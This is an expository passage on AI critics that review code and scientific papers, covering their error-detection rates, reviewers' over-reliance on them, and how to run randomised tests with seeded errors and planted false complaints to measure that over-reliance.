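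People can share the models' mistakes too. Ron and colleagues based their experiment on one from 1986, in which 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification. Those programmers' programs also failed together more often than chance would predict. An ambiguous rule about angles caused some of the agents' shared failures. Another reviewer, human or AI, could easily read such a rule the same way, so someone has to ask whoever wrote the specification what it means.

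## Using critics on scientific analyses, papers and proofs

A programmer can often settle a complaint about code by running the code, but complaints about scientific work tend to take longer to settle. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days. In a data analysis, the worst flaw may be a wrong assumption about where the data came from, which may not appear in any single line of the code or the paper.

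### An analysis with leaked data

Suppose a team trains a model to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team randomly splits its data on hospital stays into a training set and a test set of 1,000 stays, and reports that the model is right on 85% of the test set. But 600 of the test stays belong to patients who also have stays in the training set, so the model may have learned facts about those patients. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it wouldn't have in real use.

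A critic that can rerun the analysis could find this problem by looking for patient numbers that appear in both sets. It could then score the two groups of test stays separately. If the model is right on 95% of the 600 stays and 70% of the other 400, the reported figure is:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

The 70% is a better estimate of how the model would do on new patients. Returning patients might simply be easier to predict, so the critic should also retrain the model with each patient's stays kept on one side of the split. If accuracy is again close to 70%, the complaint is well supported.

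A second leak is harder to confirm. One column records whether doctors ordered antibiotics, and accuracy falls sharply when the critic removes it. The drop shows that the column matters, but not that using it is a mistake. If doctors usually place the order before the model has to make its prediction, the column is legitimate evidence. If they place it after recognising sepsis, the model's prediction only reflects their diagnosis. The column may contain only "yes" or "no", without a time, so someone has to ask the hospital.

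| Possible flaw | What a critic can check by rerunning code | What needs a domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients are in both sets | Count them, then split by patient and retrain | Whether the model is for new patients or returning ones |
| A column gives away the answer | Remove the column and compare accuracy | Whether doctors know that information at prediction time |
| The "sepsis" label is unreliable | Look for missing or contradictory labels | Whether the hospital's records identify sepsis correctly |

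Critics can find data leaks much more easily when the paper contradicts itself. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one seeded error changes a statement that the data splits don't overlap to "we train and evaluate on the same split", but another section still describes separate splits. A critic can catch that by comparing two sentences. The sepsis team, however, could truthfully write that no row appears in both sets.

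### How well critics find errors in papers

Early results on real papers were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that had led to corrections or retractions. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (recall), and only 6.1% of its complaints matched a known error (precision).

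Experts who examined some of the models' complaints found mistakes like those of a student who has misunderstood the material. One mathematics paper had a gap in its central argument, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only Section 3, the one part that the gap didn't affect. o3 also claimed that the paper misquoted a formula. The formula was correct, but common sources can write it differently, and recognising that the versions are equivalent takes knowledge of several subjects. o3 objected that the experiments in a chemistry paper used 0.2 M acid when the best concentration was supposedly 0.006–0.016 M. But 0.2 M was the concentration of the acid before mixing, and the lower range was for the final mixture.

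Newer systems do far better. Jayaram and colleagues at Google tested their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and PAT, which calls the same model many times, found 89.7%.

These scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%. They cover only errors in equations and proofs, which o3 was already much better at finding than other kinds of error, such as duplicated images. The grading was also more generous, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. The retraction notices may also have been in the newer models' training data. Still, the improvement is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it.

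Jayaram and colleagues argue that one model call per submission would have caught more than half of these errors before the papers appeared. But they report no precision, so it isn't clear how many false complaints an author would have had to read first. They discuss this problem when explaining why they didn't run a model many times. If each run gives ten complaints and has a 10% chance of including the critical error, ten runs give about 100 complaints. If the runs are independent, the chance that the error is among them is only 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

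PAT instead divides the paper into sections, uses more computing power on the harder ones, and has a final model merge the reports and search the web for signs of invented references. In a paper on Banach spaces (a type of vector space in which every vector has a length), the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A reader can check a counterexample, much like a failing test in software, without following the rest of the critique.

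### What running code adds

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, report both detection and false alarms on papers newer than the models' training data. They seeded 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Skepthical, the researchers' own tool, did best on the astrophysics papers, finding 70.6% of the errors, and GPT-5.5 with a long set of instructions did best on the machine learning papers, finding 81.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested.

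The astrophysics results show what tools can add. All three systems in the table had similar instructions. Claude Code, a coding agent, used the same Claude model as the single call but could also run scripts and download papers. Skepthical used separate modules that had to check calculations and read cited papers.

| Seeded error | Claude, single call | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
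| Wrong number or calculation | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| Wrong mathematics | 55% | 71% | 74% |
| Misrepresented citation | 21% | 27% | 47% |
| General issue, such as a contradiction | 58% | 56% | 82% |
| All errors | 53% | 61% | 71% |

Running code helped with numbers and mathematics, but agents didn't always use the tools they had. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, which probably explains much of Skepthical's lead on citations. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code ran no scripts and found just 29% of the errors. On the machine learning papers, Skepthical had no advantage on citations, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well. Skepthical also used models from three companies, so its design may not account for all of its lead.

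For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false, a large improvement on SPOT. The comparison somewhat favors these systems, because Zubeldia and colleagues first removed low-confidence complaints and then counted ambiguous ones separately. AI models did most of the judging, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical complaints.

Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. The checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. They are also often the slowest for a person to confirm. Training a second model to check a critic's claims may help, but the reviewer still needs some way to verify the remaining claims.

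### Flaws that seeded errors leave out

High scores on seeded errors don't show that a critic would notice a bad assumption like the one about antibiotics. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test for missing controls, inadequate experiments or doubtful interpretations, since these rarely have a clear right answer.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) seeded some flaws in experimental design and analysis, including reversed cause and effect. Their best system caught 85% of these but only 47% of small changes to equations. A model wrote the seeded flaws into particular passages, so a critic could find each one by reading that passage carefully. The higher score therefore may not mean that critics are better at judging research design than at checking algebra, since a critic has much less evidence in the text when a paper never mentions an assumption.

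Nguyen and colleagues also compared real human reviews with critiques from three AI systems. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty or scope. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on experiments, claims and mathematics. A reviewer who uses an AI critic might therefore do best to spend the time saved on the paper's overall argument.

Adding more AI critics may not find many more problems. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models appraising biomedical papers tended to name the same limitations, while experts named different, complementary ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83% of deliberately inserted errors, compared with 72% for the best single model.

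### Authors who receive critiques

Authors are well placed to judge a critique because they already know their own work. In pilots for two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, Google gave authors a report from a tool called PAT before the submission deadline. The tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions. More than a third of the ICML authors who answered a survey said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. About 12% said the same at STOC, which specialises in theory. At ICML, 31% ran new experiments because of the report.

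Only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, but over 90% at both found it helpful. Authors may be able to dismiss a false complaint quickly, while an outside reviewer might spend an afternoon on it. The pilots had no control group, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer the survey.

Nguyen and colleagues found that users of a public review tool liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. An AI judge classed 39% of the disliked comments as false and 17% as nitpicks. Another 22% were correct points that the author had dismissed, which could be under-reliance, although some were minor. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest.

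### The ICLR trial

The largest randomised trial in this area, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), tested AI feedback on peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. It randomly assigned about half of the conference's roughly 45,000 reviews to receive private feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system pointed out vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings or unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could ignore the feedback.

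Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison leaves out reviews that the system selected but didn't comment on, mostly because they were already good. With those included, at least 22.4% of the selected group updated, so the effect is still large.

One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer Llama model and a specific dataset. Such corrections were rare, because the system had to support them with a direct quotation from the paper. Most of its feedback was a request to be more specific.

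The revised reviews were clearer. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. Papers in the feedback group were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

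This is strong evidence that AI feedback can change what reviewers write, but Thakkar and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. The system wasn't designed to suggest new criticisms. Its timing is still worth copying in AI critics, since reviewers finished looking for problems themselves before they saw any AI comments.

### Judging a paper from an AI critique

A small study shows what might happen in the opposite order. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four people the same detailed ChatGPT-5.1 critique of a rejected ICLR paper. All four could also read the paper, but only two did. The four rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, whereas the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

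Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have drawn the ratings together by influencing which issues people noticed and how those issues were presented. This is plausible and fits the finding by Tufano and colleagues that code reviewers who start from the same AI review concentrate on the same lines. But the study by Wang and colleagues used one paper and had no group that worked without the critique, and four people might have agreed by chance. The researchers present it as a test of whether their process can work, and it is too small to show how common the effect is.

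All four found the task easier than a normal review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought it reduced the quality and worried that the critique might be biased.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper based on its own critique, it was more generous, giving the paper an 8 and finding nothing wrong with the critique. Wang and colleagues propose that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. A second person or model would first check whether the evidence supports each important criticism and whether the problem is serious enough to affect the decision.

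### The argument over automated peer review

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that current AI systems should not write paper reviews. They say automated reviewing must at least preserve the variety of expert opinion and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. The AI reviewers they tested did neither.

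For the first condition, they measured how similar the wording and content of different reviews were. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. For the second, they gave a model a paper's text and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, although nobody had done any new research.

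The case for AI assistance starts with a shortage of reviewers. Jayaram and colleagues report that submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to an estimated 74,000 in 2026. They also say that reviewers rarely check the proofs in STOC submissions in full, so without an AI check, proofs often go unchecked. Google built the tool they recommend, but they give fairly strong evidence that it finds real errors.

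The two sides disagree less than the title of the Baumann paper suggests. Its evidence about rewriting concerns scores, which a critic doesn't need to give, and polishing the prose around a sign error doesn't correct the error. The evidence about similarity does apply to critics, because reviewers who start from the same critique may all miss the same flaw. Baumann and colleagues also cite a survey from the AAAI-26 conference in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and make technical errors of their own. This supports using AI in addition to human review, but not in place of it.

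### Critiques and machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, formal verification is a much stronger check than a critique. A mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. An ordinary critic can miss a gap in a proof, but if Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it uses.

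The reader then only has to confirm that the formal statement, including its definitions and any extra assumptions, matches what the author meant. If a slip in a definition makes the conditions impossible to meet, Lean will accept a theorem that applies to nothing. For example, it is easy to prove that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, because there are no such numbers. A critic can help by requesting an example that meets all the conditions, which Lean can also check.

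AI systems have already produced important proofs in this form. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that settles the "dying percolation conjecture". Percolation theory studies grids in which each pair of neighbouring points is connected with some probability. Above a critical probability, an infinite connected cluster appears, and the theorem is that there is none exactly at the critical probability. A reader of the Lean version has to confirm that it defines the critical probability correctly and covers every dimension from two upwards, but doesn't have to follow the argument.

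When a paper has no formal proof, computer algebra can partly substitute for one. Skepthical uses it to test whether two expressions are equal and whether their units match. This can confirm that the authors rearranged an equation correctly, but not that they chose the right equation. Formal proof has the same limit in applied work. Lean could verify every step of a statistical argument about the sepsis model, but this would not show when doctors order antibiotics.

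### When the expert's answer is wrong

Most tests of critics treat a human answer as correct, but human answers are sometimes wrong. For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search and code execution.

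The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

TheoPhysEval tests solving problems rather than criticising solutions, but a critic can also check a calculation by redoing it independently and comparing the results. If its answer differs from a trusted one, the reviewer should recheck both. A test that relies on an answer key may count the critic's disagreement as a spurious complaint even when the key is wrong. SPOT has a similar weakness, because it counts any complaint about an unlisted error as false. In their case studies, Son and colleagues found one such complaint that was probably right, about a paper that gave a surface area in square centimetres instead of square metres.

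## Monitoring reviewers and critic in daily use

Companies that run a critic every day can count how often people respond to its comments. They know much less about the flaws that both the critic and the reviewer miss, and they need a deliberate test to measure those.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

By late 2025, OpenAI's critic was reviewing every pull request inside the company and over 100,000 a day outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed the code after 52.7% of its comments and over 80% of people's reactions to them were positive.

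In March 2026, Anthropic reported that 54% of its pull requests received substantive comments, up from 16% before it introduced its critic. The critic found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

These figures are good signs that people use both tools. However, the rise from 16% to 54% probably includes the critic's own comments, so it doesn't show that people read the code more carefully.

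An edit doesn't prove that a comment was right, either. An author may make a harmless change because it's quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct comment. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz described comments that looked wrong until an hour's work showed they were right. Someone with less time would have dismissed them.

The figure of less than 1% depends on people reporting the mistakes they notice. In the version Anthropic sells, each comment has optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to the tool's documentation, *Code Review*. Suppose a critic makes 1,000 complaints, 100 of them are false, and engineers mark one in 20 of the false ones. Only 0.5% of the complaints would be marked incorrect, although 10% are false. An unmarked complaint may be right, wrong or unread, and Anthropic doesn't report how many complaints its engineers rated.

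### Bugs that got past everyone

None of these figures includes flaws that both the critic and the reviewer missed. Anthropic has described one such flaw, introduced in March 2026 when its engineers changed how the coding tool Claude Code handles a session that has been idle for over an hour. The new code should have cleared Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

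According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests, and the company took over a week to find the cause. Engineers later ran the critic on the faulty pull requests again. With access to all the relevant code, it found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not the older Opus 4.6.

Past incidents can also give a rough idea of a critic's recall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had reached users, so this is good evidence that a critic can catch things people miss. But the analysis doesn't show whether reviewers would have acted on the critic's warnings.

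Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI had already started to rely on the critic as their check that code was safe. The company tracks how often problems slip through and did not yet consider this a prominent issue. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. This is more relevant than the number of edits because it concerns what happened to the code afterwards. However, they give no figures or comparison group, and improvements in OpenAI's coding models could also explain the drop. The measure also misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

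Some teams no longer require a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project where human review of pull requests is optional and AI agents do almost all of the reviewing. If nobody else reads a change, any errors the critic misses get merged unless a test catches them.

### Records from public projects

Two studies by largely the same research team examined how critics work in open-source projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that, across 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, developers adopted a far smaller share of suggestions from AI agents than from people. The researchers also looked at 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24.0%, the developer made a different fix, so the adoption rate leaves out some useful complaints.

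Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended after its first comment, with no reply. The 383 cases therefore provide little evidence about the suggestions people silently ignored, which could be worse on average or simply unread.

The second study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, before and after the projects began using AI reviewers. The time from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines of code, fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that moved quickly to AI agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier language-model reviewers.

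Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in quality, but they measured "review smells", not missed bugs. Review smells are warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines. Reviews involving AI had more of them, mainly because of Review Buddies, where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Review Buddies appeared in 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of those involving a language model and 53% of those involving an AI agent.

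The rule counts AI reviewers, so a project that runs one critic on every change will trigger it automatically. Relying on one critic could let the same kinds of flaw through every time. But the result doesn't show whether reviewers found more errors or fewer.

People's responses to the AI are more worrying. In some kinds of agent-led review, the agent posted a summary and a person answered with a single short comment in 75% to 95% of pull requests. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. A short reply may be enough for a simple change, but the records don't show whether the person made a sensible decision or relied too much on the AI.

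### Why these records can't settle cause

Teams choose which code changes a critic reviews, and that choice can make the critic look much better than it is. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews some changes without a person. The changes it reviewed caused incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers later reversed them a third as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that pass several safety checks, including one by a model that predicts which changes are risky.

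The paper gives an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% then contain 40%, so the incident rate in the safer group, divided by the rate in the riskier one, is:

(40 / 90) / (60 / 10) = 0.07

The safer changes would cause incidents only about 7% as often even if RADAR's review did nothing, so the comparison can't show how much of RADAR's good record comes from the review and how much from the choice of changes.

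A critic can also look worse than it is because of who chooses to use it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Perhaps the AI didn't help, or perhaps the most overloaded developers were the most likely to try it.

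Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as the size of a change, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how worried the author was about it. Zhong and colleagues state that their models show associations, not causes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how reviewers handle AI-written pull requests, calls for controlled and field studies of reviewers' automation bias and fatigue. Companies can run their own versions of such studies.

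### A test with seeded errors

The most direct test is to seed errors that the critic misses and see whether reviewers who read its critique find fewer of them:

1. Take real code changes and put one error in each. Bugs the team has shipped before are a good source.
2. Run the critic once on each change, save the critique, and record whether it flags the seeded error.
3. Decide at random whether each reviewer sees the saved critique.
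4. Have someone who doesn't know what the reviewer saw judge whether the review identifies the error.
5. Compare the two groups on the errors the critic didn't flag.

Saving the critique matters because a critic may flag an error on one run and miss it on the next. Both groups also face the same unflagged errors, so the difficulty of those errors can't explain a difference between the groups. Tufano and colleagues didn't report this comparison for their experiment.

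Suppose the test gives these results:

| Seeded errors | Found without the critique | Found with the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the critic | 55% | 90% |
| Not flagged | 50% | 35% |

Reviewers clearly rely on the critic too much here, but it may still be worth having. If it flags 60% of errors, the team-detection model gives an overall detection rate of 53% without the critique and 68% with it. If it flags only 30%, the gain on flagged errors and the loss on unflagged ones cancel out. Below 30%, reviewers would catch more errors without it. These rates count every error equally, so the team should also check whether the errors reviewers now miss are especially serious.

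The test needs errors that the critic misses but a reviewer could find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that errors requiring specialist knowledge are good candidates. In its small experiments with planted bugs, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much a bug relied on such knowledge. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, but all five AI reviews raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct. A team could therefore plant errors that break business rules its experienced staff know but the code doesn't state.

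The team needs a technical block that stops anyone from merging a seeded change, and should reveal each seeded error as soon as the review is over. It's also fair to tell reviewers that tests will happen, without saying when, but this may make them more careful than usual, so the test could understate how often they miss errors.

### How many reviews the test needs

A difference between a few dozen reviews could easily be due to chance. If *p₁* is the detection rate without the critique and *p₂* the rate with it, the number of reviews needed in each group is roughly:

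n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 50% to 35%:

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 = 167

A slightly more exact formula gives 170, so the team needs about 340 reviews of unflagged errors in total. If the critic flags 60% of errors, the team would need 850 reviews to reach that number with unscreened errors. Running the critic first and using mostly errors it missed takes fewer reviews. Reviewers should still see some critiques that flag the error, along with plenty of ordinary work, or they may learn that the critic is unreliable in tests.

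The formula also assumes that every review is independent. In practice, a careful reviewer will find more errors than a careless one every time, so ten reviews by one person tell the team less than one review each by ten people. If every reviewer stays in one group, the team should multiply the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of reviews per person, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results from the same person. With five reviews each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4. These are the approximate numbers for several possible effects:

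| Fall in detection | Reviews per group, one per person | Reviews per group, five per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 390 | 545 |
| 50% to 35% | 170 | 240 |
| 50% to 30% | 95 | 130 |
| 50% to 25% | 60 | 80 |

The team would need fewer reviews if each person reviewed some changes with the critique and others without it, because it could then compare each person's results in the two conditions. But habits from one condition may carry over to the other. The team should also use many different errors, because if 170 people all review the same one, the result may apply only to that error.

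At 40 minutes each, 340 reviews would take about 227 hours, which is a lot of work for many teams. A team that could manage only 50 per group would reliably detect a fall in the share of errors caught only if it dropped from 50% to about 24% or lower. If its test found no significant difference, reviewers could still be missing many more errors than before. Small teams would do better to combine results over several months or with other teams.

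### Sound code and false complaints

A test for reviewers should include sound changes as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on faulty code alone. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Of the 47 defects that reached the review, the models caught between 31 and 46, but they also rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.

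To measure commission errors, the team can add a false complaint to the critique of a sound change and record how often reviewers accept it. It is best to reuse false complaints the critic has made before, because they sound like its other comments. For example, the team could use the claim that "../" bypasses the "/safedir" check. A control group should review the same code without the planted complaint, since some people might raise the objection themselves.

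Planted complaints also help explain changes in the everyday figures. If authors used to edit their code after 50% of the critic's comments and now do so after 70%, the critic may have improved or people may have stopped checking. If they also accept more planted complaints than before, they are probably checking less.

### Repeating the test over months

A single test soon goes out of date. Reviewers may approve more as they gain experience, as people did in *Habituation at the Gate*, and the critic changes too. Opus 4.7 may flag an error that Opus 4.6 misses, so the team has to run each new version of the critic on the seeded errors and sort them again. The team also needs new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones.

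Every round should include a new group without the critique. Otherwise, a fall in detection could mean the new errors were harder to find. Spreading the tests out also makes them more manageable. Twenty reviewers who each took one test a week would reach 340 reviews in 17 weeks, although the total would need to be larger because each reviewer is tested repeatedly.

Anthropic already does some related checks. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that new AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where a person has to approve their comments. Staff try to get malicious changes past the reviewers, and people later check a sample of automated approvals, with risky ones sampled more heavily. The malicious changes test the critic but not the people using it. Checking a sample can reveal flaws that everyone missed, but it will work best if the checkers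 don't see the critic's output first.

Measures that take less effort can show where to test next. One is the share of changes that nobody reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that this fell from over 50% to about 12% for changes written by AI agents, close to the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Another is how quickly people approve a change after a clean report. Teams should also count failed reviews separately. When Anthropic's critic crashes or runs out of time, it posts no findings and doesn't block the change, so a hurried reviewer could mistake the failure for a clean report.

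### When to change the settings

The right response depends on which kind of error is increasing:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| People with the critique find fewer unflagged errors than people without it | They search less, or trust the critic's silence | Hide the critique until they submit their own findings, starting with high-risk code |
| People often accept planted false complaints | They don't check complaints | Require a failing test or a quoted line of code with each complaint |
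| People dismiss correct complaints about seeded errors | The critic makes too many weak complaints, or explains good ones badly | Limit nitpicks and ask for clearer evidence |
| More bugs turn up in changes that had a clean report | The critic misses too much | Give it more context or a higher effort setting |
| People keep dismissing one type of complaint | An instruction is too broad | Narrow the instruction or remove it |

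Developers can make several of these changes without retraining the critic. Anthropic lets teams limit the number of nitpicks and require evidence for certain claims. When developers run a review themselves, a lower effort setting gives fewer, more certain findings, while a higher setting covers more but may include doubtful findings. Developers can also use the test results to replace guesses about how often a complaint is correct in the formula for a comment's value.

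A new instruction is worth testing on sound code as well as faulty code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for written rules about a team's own code. The critic made 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. The tests also included safe changes that the critic was supposed to leave alone, because broad rules could easily create noise. Srikanth recommends trying each rule on one change that breaks it, one that looks similar but is safe, and one that is unrelated.

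Fixing one problem can cause another. For example, if a team finds bugs in work where the critic reported none, and then sets the critic to report more, people may soon dismiss more of its complaints. If possible, the team should change one setting at a time and try each change on a random half of its projects first, so that it can compare the two halves directly instead of guessing what else changed that month.
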